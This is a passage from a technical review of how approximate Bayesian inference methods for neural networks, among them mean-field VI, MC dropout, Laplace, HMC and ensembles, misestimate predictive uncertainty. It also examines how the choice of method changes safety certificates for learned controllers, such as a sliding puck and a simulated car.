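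Defenders of dropout can answer the complaint about data by tuning the dropout rate. Concrete dropout, a variant that replaces the on–off switches with a smooth approximation, learns the rate by gradient descent along with the weights. For linear regression, *Deep Insights* proves that the best rate under the variational objective goes to zero as data accumulate, and the posterior shrinks to a point as it should. Its results for deep networks are mixed. In networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, the ELBO was a good guide to predictive quality at two assumed noise levels. At a third, higher noise level, a rate of 0.5 had a better ELBO than no dropout but gave worse predictions on test data. Osband and colleagues concede that tuning the rate improves the approximation asymptotically, but note that it does not guarantee anything about the error relative to exact inference.

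Even at a fixed dropout rate, the single-unit calculation does not carry over directly to a large network. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on growing portions of a standard photo collection with dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5. The measured epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the data grew. Two mechanisms could explain this. Training favours weights that make the output insensitive to which units are missing, and a classifier's probabilities saturate once the correct class is far ahead, so different dropout masks give nearly the same probabilities. A dynamics model predicts positions and velocities, which do not saturate, so only the first mechanism could reduce its uncertainty. Even for classifiers, the decline is not guaranteed, since epistemic uncertainty rose with more data when Rosso and colleagues combined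 dropout with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss.

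## Where do the approximations get a model's uncertainty wrong?

The thruster example compared distributions over weights, but a controller depends on predictions. The important quantity is therefore the variance of the predicted next state at the states and actions that occur during control.

Many of the states and actions that a new controller reaches will not be in the dataset, because the recorded transitions lie along the trajectories of earlier controllers. If half of the runs pushed the puck along the upper edge of the plane and half along the lower edge, the data form two bands with nothing between them, and a new controller that goes through the middle relies on predictions in the gap. There can also be gaps among the actions, for example when the records contain gentle and hard pushes but no moderate ones. A good model's predictive uncertainty should be higher in the gap than in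 the bands, which is called in-between uncertainty.

### Networks with one hidden layer

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves two limits on in-between uncertainty for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,a)$ for an activation $a$. Here $s^2(x)$ is the variance of the network's output at input $x$ over draws of the weights, excluding process noise.

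The limit for mean-field Gaussian posteriors concerns a point $r$ on the line segment between two inputs $p$ and $q$. It states that

$$s^2(r) \le s^2(p) + s^2(q)$$

in either of two cases:

- The segment passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than $p$ and $q$ are.
- The segment crosses a plane $x_d = 0$ at right angles, and $r$ is closer to that plane than $p$ and $q$ are.

Standard preprocessing shifts the data to have mean zero, so the origin usually lies among the data. If the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 at two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, its standard deviation at the origin is at most 0.14, however far apart the clusters are.

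For MCD with dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs, $s^2(x)$ is convex in $x$, so on any line segment it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two endpoints.

The proof for MCD is short. The network's output is

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i \max\big(0, a_i(x)\big) + b,$$

where each $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Dropout makes only the output weights $w_i$ random, and it does so independently, so the variances add:

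$$s^2(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\max\big(0, a_i(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b).$$

Each squared term is convex because it is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other. A sum of convex terms with non-negative coefficients is also convex. The mean-field proof must also account for random input weights, so its bound is looser.

The independence of the output weights rules out in-between uncertainty. Suppose the data lie at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, and three ReLU hidden units have inputs $x+1$, $x$ and $x-1$. With output weights $c$, $-2c$ and $c$, the output is a tent of height $c$ at $x=0$ that falls to zero at both data points. If $c$ is a standard normal variable, the standard deviation is 1 in the middle and 0 at the data. This requires the three weights to vary together. If they are independent, the variance at $x=1$ is four times the variance of the first weight plus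 the variance of the second. A standard deviation of at most 0.1 at $x=1$ then limits the standard deviation at $x=0$ to 0.05.

These limits follow from the family of distributions alone, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot remove them. The mean-field limit also applies to a Laplace approximation with a diagonal covariance.

A convex variance is not necessarily wrong, since exact Bayesian linear regression also has one. The limits matter only if the network's exact posterior widens in the gap. Foong and colleagues checked this by fitting networks with 50 ReLUs to two clusters of points in a plane and comparing VI and MCD with two references, HMC and a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and it has exact formulas for its predictions. With suitably scaled priors, the posterior of a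 Bayesian neural network converges to that of a particular Gaussian process as the hidden layer grows. The two references were almost indistinguishable, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. VI and MCD were as confident between the clusters as at the data. Since two very different computations agree, the missing uncertainty is almost certainly due to the approximations and not to the model or prior.

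### Sigmoid and tanh units

The theorems cover ReLUs but not sigmoid units, whose output levels off at 0 and 1. The square of a sigmoid is not convex, so the proof for MCD fails, but a weaker bound still holds. Along any segment from $p$ to $q$, each unit's output only rises or only falls, so its square at a point $r$ between them is no larger than at one of the ends. Summing over the units gives $s^2(r) \le s^2(p) + s^2(q)$.

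Mean-field posteriors over sigmoid networks can be very uncertain between two points where they are nearly certain. Take a single sigmoid unit with output weight 1 and pre-activation $20x + b$, where $b$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The unit is almost certainly off at $x=-1$ and almost certainly on at $x=1$, but at $x=0$ it could be either. The output's standard deviation is about 0.42 at $x=0$ and less than 0.01 at the two ends. However, training may not find posteriors with this in-between uncertainty.

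A small experiment suggests that mean-field VI often does not become more uncertain in gaps between data. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) trained a network with 50 tanh units (shifted and rescaled sigmoids) on two separate stretches of a noisy sine wave. The error bars from mean-field VI were about as wide in the gap as at the data, while those from HMC widened in the gap. The error bars from VI with a full covariance matrix also widened there, but were slightly too wide at the data.

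### Does depth help?

A second hidden layer removes the limit in principle. The *Expressiveness* paper proves that, for any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function on a bounded region, some ReLU network with two hidden layers can match both as closely as desired, under either a mean-field or a dropout distribution. The dropout result fails at every depth if dropout also deletes inputs. The mean-field construction has two units in its last hidden layer. The earlier weights are nearly deterministic and make one unit output the desired mean (shifted to be positive) and the other the desired standard deviation. The output weight on the first unit is fixed near 1, and the weight on the second has mean 0 and variance 1.

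The theorem covers the mean and variance at each input separately, but not the covariance between predictions at different inputs. A simulation that keeps the same weights throughout depends on that covariance, but the model that Wicker and colleagues certify does not, because it draws new weights at every step.

In practice, training did not find these solutions. Foong and colleagues divided the limiting Gaussian process's standard deviation by each approximation's at 300 points along a line through both clusters. VI and MCD were often overconfident by a factor of about ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them. Adding layers did not help, and random clusters in five dimensions gave similar results. The objective is partly responsible, because maximising the ELBO removed the correct in-between uncertainty even when training started from a distribution that had it.

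Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that the mean-field assumption becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper. A deep network can represent similar functions with many different weights, and in some regions of its posterior the weights may be nearly independent. They used HMC to sample the posteriors of classifiers with about 1,000 weights, then fitted a full-covariance Gaussian and a diagonal one to the samples around a single peak. The extra error of the diagonal Gaussian was large for shallow networks and almost disappeared for deep ones. On a small flower-classification dataset, full-covariance VI did better than mean-field VI in networks with one hidden layer, but not in deeper ones. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a mean-field network with two sufficiently wide hidden layers can match an entire predictive density, but they acknowledge that VI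 may not find the match.

Farquhar and colleagues compare distributions over weights and average scores on classification tests, whose inputs mostly resemble the training data, whereas Foong and colleagues look at regression predictions in the gap. A model can have a good average score and still be ten times overconfident in a region that the test set hardly covers. A dynamics model performs regression, and a new controller may take it into such a region, so the evidence from Foong and colleagues is more relevant here. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that the mean-field assumption can cause problems in networks with a single hidden layer, like the one that Wicker and colleagues certified for the puck.

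Missing in-between uncertainty can also spoil data collection. On a 14-dimensional dataset about ship propulsion, Foong and colleagues started with five training points and added 50 more, each time choosing the point with the highest predicted variance. With one hidden layer, this gave mean-field VI a test error of 0.94, against 0.15 for points chosen at random. Choosing by variance also raised MCD's error from 0.22 to 0.69, but it lowered the limiting Gaussian process's error from 0.12 to 0.04. Selection by VI's variance had missed whole clusters near the centre of the data and picked too many points from the outside. With four hidden layers, choosing by variance was about as good as choosing at random for both approximations, while it still cut the Gaussian process's error by a factor of three. An agent that explores wherever its dynamics model is uncertain could leave the same kind of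 gap unexplored.

### Dropout error bars that hardly change

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested MCD on a sine wave added to a random parabola. The inputs ran from −1.3 to 1.3, with no training data between −0.5 and 0.5. For 15, 50 and 150 training points, they compared MCD with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network sampled by the same variant of HMC that Farquhar and colleagues used.

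All three methods fitted the curve better with more data. The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the sampled network were narrow near the data and wider in the gap and beyond the ends. MCD's intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. Raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.2 made them wider overall, but they still did not widen in the gap. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, MCD's variance was again constant, even though its errors inside the hole were large.

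The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs and a dropout rate of 0.15, so the convexity theorem did not make this result inevitable. Training again failed to use what a second layer makes possible. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the sampled network used tanh units. Combining several dropout networks trained from different random starting weights produced wider intervals in the gap, since their predictions were similar near the data and differed elsewhere. However, this requires training the model several times, which removes much of MCD's computational advantage.

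### Laplace approximations can be too wide

Sampled Laplace, by contrast, tends to overestimate uncertainty. In the sine-wave experiment with tanh units, its error bars were so wide that they filled the plot, and Foong and colleagues left the method out of the figure. Linearised Laplace uses the same Gaussian over the weights but, like HMC, was confident at the data and uncertain in the gap.

*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) explains the difference with a classifier that has one input and a probability that should rise from 0 to 1. The Laplace Gaussian is symmetric about the trained slope, so it puts some mass on weights that the data contradict. With those weights, the actual network gives a probability that falls from 1 to 0. The linearised version extrapolates from the network's behaviour near the trained weights, so it avoids these reversals.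 The Gauss–Newton approximation to the curvature already treats the network as linear, so sampling through the nonlinear network combines two inconsistent models. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the underfitting of plain Laplace as well known and adds that the approximation depends on how one parameterises the network, which can make it unstable.

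Linearised Laplace also did well on real data. Foong and colleagues took standard regression datasets, sorted them by one input at a time, and held out the middle third as a test set. On two of the datasets, an ordinary trained network had an average log-likelihood dozens or hundreds of nats below that of linearised Laplace, and mean-field VI did about as badly as the ordinary network. A difference of ten nats means one model gave the observed value about 22,000 times the probability density the other did. On three other datasets the ordinary network was competitive, so a gap in the data is not always harmful. Linearised Laplace was the only method that did well on random test sets and avoided very low likelihoods on the held-out middles.

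ReLUs caused problems for the Laplace approximation in the same experiments, so the Laplace runs used only tanh units. According to *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the linearised version is often better calibrated than sampled Laplace in deep networks, but the linear approximation can be poor far from the training data. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the strength of the weight penalty, which acts as the prior, strongly affects the predictive variance and cannot be chosen in advance. The weight-box method cannot certify the linearised version, despite its better record.

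Laplace can also be too narrow if the model itself is wrong. Gibson, Tipton and colleagues (2026), in *Ribbon*, compare the usual Laplace covariance for $n$ observations with the amount by which the fitted weights would vary from one dataset to another:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac1n H^{-1}}_{\text{Laplace, flat prior}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\tfrac1n H^{-1} H_F H^{-1}}_{\text{variation between datasets}}.$$

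Here $H$ is the average curvature per observation, and $H_F$ is the average outer product of the loss gradient with itself. The two expressions agree for large datasets if the model is correct. If a linear dynamics model instead assumes noise with half its true standard deviation, $H_F$ is four times $H$, and Laplace gives half the actual spread of the fitted weights. The exact posterior uses the same wrong noise level and has the same error, so checking Laplace against HMC would not reveal it.

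### Comparisons of VI, HMC and ensembles

Mean-field VI can look as good as HMC on average test scores. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, trained small classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points, after removing a square in the middle from the training data. They included ensembles, which are groups of networks trained from different starting weights, and repulsive ensembles, whose training also pushes the members apart.

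| Method | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.060 | 0.052 |
| Repulsive ensemble of ten | 0.057 | 0.041 |
| Mean-field VI | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| HMC | 0.047 | 0.032 |

The small difference between VI and HMC in Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, is well within the variation across random seeds. Maps of the two models' uncertainty looked less alike. In the missing square, VI represented its uncertainty as overlap between the two classes, which more data would not reduce. HMC separated the overlap from the lack of data more cleanly. Haußmann and colleagues warn that the gap between VI and HMC can be large when the weights are strongly correlated or the posterior has well-separated peaks.

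Their regression example tested a Gaussian process, mean-field VI, a repulsive ensemble and conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set the width of its intervals. Within the range of the training data, all four methods' intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. None stayed well calibrated when the test also included points outside that range, where predictions depend mostly on the prior and the network's design.

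*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for sampling. On regression tasks with networks of about 700 weights, not much larger than the puck network, Markov chain sampling gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates overall than Laplace, mean-field VI and ensembles of ten networks.

Adding a local Gaussian to each member of an ensemble does not always help. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, ranked five methods by the log probability of test data, with 1 as the best rank. Among single networks, SWAG, which adds a local Gaussian, had an average rank of 1.4 and the ordinary network 4.6. Among ensembles of 20, those with ordinary members had an average rank of 2.2 and those with SWAG members 3.1. On unfamiliar data, ensembles with local Gaussians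 did slightly better than ordinary ones, but this often came with worse predictions on familiar data.

### Predicting many steps ahead

A model that predicts the next state accurately can still be inaccurate when a controller needs it to predict many steps ahead from its own predictions. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) compares training objectives for the same model, a network with a variational posterior over only the last layer. On recordings from a balancing unicycle robot, standard one-step training gave a median squared error of 0.005 for the next state, compared with 0.010 for training on the model's own 40-step predictions. After 100 steps, the median errors were 0.371 for one-step training and 0.021 for 40-step training.

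They also found that clustered data can make a model too uncertain. In a simulated system that circles a loop at varying speed, about 82% of the samples came from the slow stretches because they were recorded at fixed intervals. The model learned one noise level for each coordinate, and larger errors in the fast stretches pushed it above the true value of 0.01. As a rough illustration, if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 in 82% of the data and 0.05 in the rest, the best single noise level is about 0.023. This is more than twice the standard deviation in the slow stretches and less than half of that in the fast ones. A loss that penalises large errors linearly instead of quadratically brought the learned noise close to the true value.

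With such a loss, the result no longer approximates the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and the weight of the KL penalty becomes a setting to tune. Brunzema and colleagues report that a larger weight can make the intervals contain the true trajectory more often. They did not test the models in closed-loop control.

Keeping correlations between units improves accuracy more reliably than it improves uncertainty estimates. In *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation*, Wright, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained dynamics models one transition at a time with update formulas from Kalman smoothing, a standard method for estimating changing states. One version keeps these correlations, and they compared it with KBNN, an earlier method that drops them.

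| Task and measure (lower is better) | Full covariance | KBNN |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, one-step error | 0.082 | 0.117 |
| Pole on a cart, ten-step error | 1.448 | 1.592 |
| Pole on a cart, negative log-likelihood | −4.787 | −5.714 |
| Industrial benchmark, one-step error | 8.985 | 10.321 |
| Industrial benchmark, ten-step error | 36.302 | 39.840 |
| Industrial benchmark, negative log-likelihood | 18.594 | 20.016 |

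The ten-step differences are within the reported margins. On the cart task, KBNN made larger one-step errors but had the better log-likelihood, so its predicted uncertainty must have matched its errors more closely. Wright and colleagues also changed other parts of the algorithm, so the table does not isolate the effect of correlations.

### Where overconfidence is the rule

In regression, mean-field VI and MCD are usually overconfident when a small network predicts between clusters of data. With one hidden layer of ReLUs, this is unavoidable wherever the exact posterior is wider than the theorems' limits. In deeper networks and tanh networks, training often produces overconfidence, but it is not mathematically necessary. The two methods are not usually overconfident at the clusters themselves, where they can be too uncertain. Sampled Laplace is not usually overconfident either, and its intervals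 are often too wide. Outside the range of the data, even methods that widen their intervals may not widen them by the right amount.

As with the two thrusters, a mean-field model can err in both directions, here within a single closed-loop run. If a controller crosses a gap between two clusters of recorded states, the model will tend to underestimate the risk from obstacles in the gap and may overestimate the risk from obstacles near the clusters.

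## How far apart are certificates computed under two methods?

If a model can be overconfident in one place and underconfident in another, its certificate could be higher or lower than the one an exact posterior would give. The only direct measurement appears to be in the journal paper by Wicker and colleagues. They certified the sliding puck under a posterior sampled with HMC and again under a posterior from a method they call variational inference. With controllers trained in the usual way, the average certified lower bound was 0.212 under HMC and 0.399 under the other method, a ratio of 1.88. The two runs differed in more than the inference method, so it may not account for the whole ratio.

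### The experiment

The comparison uses obstacle layout v1, which has a single obstacle directly between the puck's starting point and the goal. At each time step, the puck's position changes by 0.35 times its velocity. Friction removes 7% of the velocity, and the controller's force, between −1 and 1 in each direction, changes it by up to 0.07. These equations are linear and, as printed, contain no noise. The dynamics model, a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 sigmoid units, has to learn them from data.

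The procedure starts from randomly chosen states and actions, then repeatedly fits the BNN, improves the controller on it, and runs the controller on the true system to collect more transitions. On v1 this took 15 episodes of 20 trajectories, each up to 25 steps, which gives at most 7,500 transitions after the initial sample. The controller is a table with one action per cell of a coarse grid. The reward is the distance moved towards the goal, minus a penalty for being close to obstacles. Wicker and colleagues call the resulting controller the learned policy.

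They also synthesised a policy to maximise the certificate. Working backwards from the deadline, the algorithm tries 100 force vectors in every cell at every time step and keeps the one with the highest lower bound. The BNN does not change during synthesis.

| Policy and posterior | Average certified bound | Coverage | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, "VI" | 0.399 | 0.696 | 0.832 |
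| Learned, HMC | 0.212 | 0.639 | 0.789 |
| Synthesised, "VI" | 0.762 | 0.851 | 1.00 |
| Synthesised, HMC | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.94 |

The 2023 preprint and the journal version report the same numbers. Coverage is the share of cells with a bound above zero, so a cell certified at 0.001 counts as covered. The average bound includes cells with a bound of zero, so dividing it by the coverage gives the average among covered cells. For the learned policies, this is 0.57 under "VI" and 0.33 under HMC. Most of the gap in the average bound therefore comes from higher bounds in covered cells, and only a little from covering more cells.

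These averages weight every cell equally, including combinations of position and velocity that the controller may never reach. The ratio at the puck's starting state could be larger or smaller than 1.88.

### The difference in uncertainty

Wicker and colleagues report that epistemic uncertainty was 5 to 10 times lower under "VI" than under HMC. A caption elsewhere in the paper defines the plotted quantity as the variance of the predictive distribution, so the standard deviation was about 2.2 to 3.2 times lower.

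A difference of that size could easily produce the gap in the certificates. In the one-weight example, doubling the posterior's standard deviation cut the two-step certificate by a factor of 1.95, already a little more than the puck's ratio.

Wicker and colleagues give essentially this explanation, citing earlier findings that VI underestimates uncertainty, and they describe its bound as tighter. But a higher bound is not necessarily tighter, since some of the gap between the methods may come from a difference in predicted risk rather than in how far each bound falls below its model's own reach-avoid probability. Measuring each contribution requires those probabilities from the same cells, which the paper does not report.

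Simulated success exceeds the average bound by 0.43 for "VI" and 0.58 for HMC. These differences do not measure the slack either, because the bounds are averaged over the whole state space, while the plotted runs begin at the puck's initial state.

### Where the simulated runs took place

How far simulated success supports the certificate depends on whether Wicker and colleagues simulated the BNN or the true system. Runs on the BNN estimate the model's own reach-avoid probability, so they can expose an error in the proof or the code but not in the posterior. Only runs on the true system can show whether the certified model overestimates the puck's true reach-avoid probability.

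The paper's main text describes the plotted trajectories as runs on the BNN, but the caption for the synthesised policies places them in the real environment. Neither passage makes clear where the success rates in the table come from. The 2021 conference paper states that the corresponding estimates come from simulating the BNN.

The puck's equations include no noise, so with a fixed starting state and a deterministic controller, every run on the true system would be identical and the success rate would be either 0 or 1. A rate of 0.789 is therefore easier to explain if the runs took place on the BNN, where noise and redrawn weights make each trajectory different. Random starting states or an unlisted source of noise would also explain it, so it remains unclear whether the runs used the BNN or the true system.

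All four average bounds lie below the corresponding success rates. The study shows that certificates can differ widely between two posteriors, but these averages are not enough to tell whether any individual certificate was violated. For example, if two cells have bounds of 0.95 and 0.05, their average is 0.5. A true success rate of 0.8 from the first cell would be above that average but would still violate the cell's own bound of 0.95.

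The success rates themselves are uncertain. For the comparison between layouts, Wicker and colleagues used 500 trajectories. With 500 independent runs per policy, the difference of 0.043 between the learned policies has a standard error of about 0.025, so it could be due to chance. The difference between 0.94 and 1.00 for the synthesised policies is too large for that. (The figure of 0.789 cannot be a simple share of 500 runs, since 394 successes give 0.788 and 395 give 0.790. It may be an average over several batches.)

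### Other differences between the two runs

According to the appendix, Wicker and colleagues computed the posterior labelled "VI" with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the optimiser's path instead of minimising a divergence. SWAG is therefore not variational inference as the paper's main text defines it. The 2021 conference paper did use a variational method, Variational Online Gauss–Newton, but did not compare it with HMC.

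Findings about VI therefore do not directly explain why the puck's posterior was narrower. A SWAG posterior can be too narrow for a different reason, as it was for the sum of the two thruster weights. Its width also depends on the learning rate, which was 0.025 with a decay of 0.1. A mean-field posterior fitted to the same data might have given a certificate above 0.399, below 0.212 or between the two.

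The two methods also did not approximate the same exact posterior. HMC used a prior with twice the variance given by a standard rule for initialising networks. According to the appendix, SWAG has no prior over the weights. HMC also needs an assumed noise variance, because the Gaussian log-likelihood divides the squared prediction error by it, but the appendix does not list the value used. Where the data determine the weights well, the posterior variance is roughly proportional to the assumed noise variance. An assumed noise standard deviation 2.2 to 3.2 times too high could then produce the entire reported difference in uncertainty, even with perfect sampling.

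The HMC run may not have sampled its posterior well. It kept 500 samples after a burn-in of 25, with ten leapfrog steps per sample, or roughly 5,250 steps in total. Wicker and colleagues do not report a convergence check, so the lower certificate is not necessarily the correct one.

The amount of training also affects the certificates. In a separate experiment on v1, Wicker and colleagues trained the "VI" model for 10, 50, 250 or 1,500 epochs (passes through the data) and compared its ten-step predictions with the true trajectory. The errors were considerable after 10 epochs and still accumulated noticeably after 50, but after 250 and 1,500 epochs the predictions were close to the true trajectory. The synthesised policies and their certificates improved as the fit improved.

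A certificate can change a great deal even when the inference method stays the same. A low certificate also does not always reflect appropriate caution. For example, a model trained for 10 epochs can get a low certificate because it predicts the wrong motion, rather than because it is too uncertain about the right motion.

If each inference method went through its own training loop, as the description suggests, the two models led to different controllers, which visited different states and collected different data. The comparison then combines the inference method's direct effect on the posterior with the effects of different data and a different controller. Even the 5- to 10-fold drop in variance may partly reflect where each controller collected transitions. A cleaner experiment would fit both posteriors to one fixed dataset, with the same prior and noise level, and certify the same controller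 under each.

Wicker and colleagues compared the methods on only one layout and did not report the spread over random seeds. Their HMC results on other layouts give a rough idea of the variation. The average bounds for learned policies were 0.212 on v1, 0.192 on a layout with two additional obstacles, and 0.189 on a zigzag course between five triangles. The "VI" result of 0.399 is far outside this range, which makes it less likely that the difference is purely an accident of training, but changing the layout is a poor substitute for changing the seed. Coverage in the same three HMC runs was 0.639, 0.484 and 0.193, so the patterns of certified cells were quite different despite the similar averages.

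### Why synthesis may close the gap

Synthesis raised the average bound by a factor of 3.7 under HMC and 1.9 under "VI", leaving the two averages almost equal. This is probably because the algorithm can choose actions that still succeed when the model's prediction is somewhat wrong. Choosing such actions helps the controller for the wider posterior more.

Suppose a controller steers a puck past an obstacle for ten steps. At each step the puck's sideways position has an independent Gaussian error, with a standard deviation of 0.1 under the narrow posterior and 0.2 under the wide one.

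| Clearance from the obstacle | Chance of passing safely, narrow posterior | Chance of passing safely, wide posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.987 | 0.501 |
| 0.6 | Nearly 1 | 0.987 |

Doubling the clearance reduces the ratio between the two probabilities from 1.97 to 1.01 without changing either posterior. Ordinary training does little to favour the wider route, because its reward penalises closeness to the obstacle by a fixed formula that does not depend on the model's uncertainty. Synthesis would favour the wider route because the bound is higher there. This works only if the layout has room, so the gap would remain in a corridor that allows a clearance of only 0.3 on either side.

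Synthesis can also reduce slack. The 2021 conference paper offers better evidence of this than the journal version, because it averages the bounds only over the states where the simulated runs begin. For a puck navigating without an obstacle, synthesis raised the average bound from 0.444 to 0.960 and simulated success from 0.738 to 0.986, so the slack shrank from 0.29 to 0.03. The bound rose from 0.668 to 0.971 for a hovercraft and from 0.786 to 0.855 for a car on a zigzag course, with simulated success at 1.00 before and after synthesis in both cases. These tests used one inference method, 100 runs per estimate, and starting states close to the goal, so they show that synthesis can tighten a bound but not that it removes differences between posteriors.

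Part of the convergence in the journal paper may come from a change in how the bound is calculated. The printed algorithm for certifying a fixed policy sets a target equal to the highest next-step value in neighbouring cells and counts only the weights certain to reach it. The synthesis algorithm instead draws 250 weight vectors, finds the worst next-step value for each, and averages these values.

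The target method can give a wide posterior a much lower value than averaging does. Suppose half of the posterior's weights lead to cells with a value of 0.9 and the other half to cells with a value of 0.8. Ignoring noise, the target method gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while averaging gives 0.85. A narrow posterior whose weights all lead to cells with a value of 0.9 gets 0.9 under both methods. Switching from targets to averages would therefore cut the ratio of the narrow posterior's value to the wide posterior's from 2 to 1.06, with no change in the controller.

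Wicker and colleagues may have made this switch, judging by their reported numbers. In the certification formula, each step before the goal multiplies the bound by at most 0.96, to allow for noise beyond the cutoff. Yet the synthesised HMC policy has an average bound of 0.976 among covered cells. For the formula to give that average, about a third of all cells would have to lie inside the goal, even if every other covered cell were only one step away. The synthesis algorithm as printed omits the noise factor, which would explain the high average. If the table contains this algorithm's output, the synthesised figures are not strict lower bounds, and the learned and synthesised rows are not directly comparable.

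Wicker and colleagues say that HMC still gives the more conservative guarantees after synthesis. This is true of coverage, which is 0.808 under HMC and 0.851 under the other method, but not of the average bound, which is slightly higher under HMC.

Similar certificates also do not show that the two controllers are equally safe, because each synthesised controller has a certificate only under the posterior used to design it. An algorithm that picks the best of 100 actions by a model's estimates tends to favour actions whose risk the model underestimates, so an overconfident posterior could produce both a high certificate and a poor controller. Certifying the "VI" controller under the HMC posterior would test this. If its average bound stayed near 0.76, the controller would be safe according to both models, whereas a drop to 0.2 would mean that synthesis had closed the gap between the certificates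 only by fitting each controller to its own model. The paper does not report this test.

### Later comparisons

A limited search found no later study that compares closed-loop certificates under two inference methods, including MCD and Laplace. The closest work is a thesis by one of the same researchers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker (2021) assessed posteriors from five inference methods, but for the robustness of single predictions.

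Engineers use a range of approximate posteriors for control. *Integrating Bayesian methods with neural network–based model predictive control* (2025) reviews variational, sampling and Laplace methods for controllers that repeatedly plan ahead with a learned model. *Dropout MPC* (2024) builds such a controller from MCD. It treats networks with different dropout masks as an ensemble of dynamics models and uses every member to optimise the planned trajectory.

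In robotics, the choice of approximation can depend on how much computation it needs. *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2024) reports that variational methods performed poorly in preliminary experiments and that full ensembles needed too much computation. It uses Laplace and MCD instead, partly because both need little computation and memory and work with networks that are already trained. No one seems to have measured how much a certificate would change between those two methods.

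## Do other safety estimates change with the method too?

Researchers have compared HMC, VI and MCD on safety measures other than closed-loop certificates. In those studies, the BNN steers a car or labels an image instead of predicting the next state, so its posterior affects safety differently.

### Steering a simulated car

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) trained BNNs to steer in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The network takes a small greyscale camera image and assigns a probability to each of several steering-angle ranges, and the controller applies the most likely one. A run counts as safe if the simulated car stays inside boundaries marked on the road, regardless of the network's confidence.

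In the main test, the car started about ten metres before a roundabout and had to take the first exit. The training data came from the simulator's autopilot in clear weather at noon, and the tests added other weather conditions.

| Inference method | Estimated safety, all weathers | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.766 | Often strayed outside the boundaries |
| VI | 0.91 | Consistent across weathers, sometimes veered into the centre lane |
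| MCD | 0.58 | Perfect in the training weather, failed in rain |

Each estimate is the share of simulated runs that stayed safe, and it comes with a sampling guarantee. If the runs are independent and their number $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\log\frac{2}{\gamma},$$

the estimate is within $\theta$ of the true probability, except with a chance of at most $\gamma$. Michelmore and colleagues used $\theta = 0.05$ but do not state $\gamma$ for these runs. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the formula requires 738 runs. Unlike a certificate, such an estimate has a small chance of being wrong by more than the stated margin, but it has no slack.

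The three intervals do not overlap, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the differences. But the guarantee covers only one trained network per method, in one simulator, with one mix of weather. Training the same network again from a different random start could change its score, and the paper does not report by how much.

MCD's score depends heavily on the mix of weather. It was 0.87 before the rainy runs were counted. If MCD failed every rainy run, a third of the runs must have been rainy to bring the total down to 0.58. On the same assumption, if HMC scored 0.766 in every weather, MCD would rank above HMC in any test with less than about 12% rainy runs. Michelmore and colleagues expect MCD would score perfectly if they retrained it in all weathers.

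The three networks shared much of their structure. In each, Michelmore and colleagues fixed the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, and the first fully connected layer after them. Only the later layers had a posterior. MCD applied dropout to the last three layers, with learned rates of 0.08 to 0.1, while VI and HMC had four layers with uncertain weights. The posteriors therefore do not represent uncertainty about the features, which rain could distort. But the features cannot fully explain MCD's failure in rain, because the VI network used features from the MCD network and did not fail.

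### Why the widest posterior did not drive most safely

Michelmore and colleagues attribute HMC's lower score to its wide variance. It is not obvious how variance would push a car off the road, because the controller applies the most likely steering range and ignores the spread around it. The controller may have averaged too few sampled networks. Suppose there are two steering ranges and the controller averages nine networks, each almost certain of its own choice. The average is right practically every time if 95% of the posterior's networks choose correctly, but only about 73% of the time if 60% do, although an average over the whole posterior would always be right. The paper does not give the number of samples per decision. It also does not give the networks' accuracy on the driving data, so the HMC network may simply have fitted the data less well.

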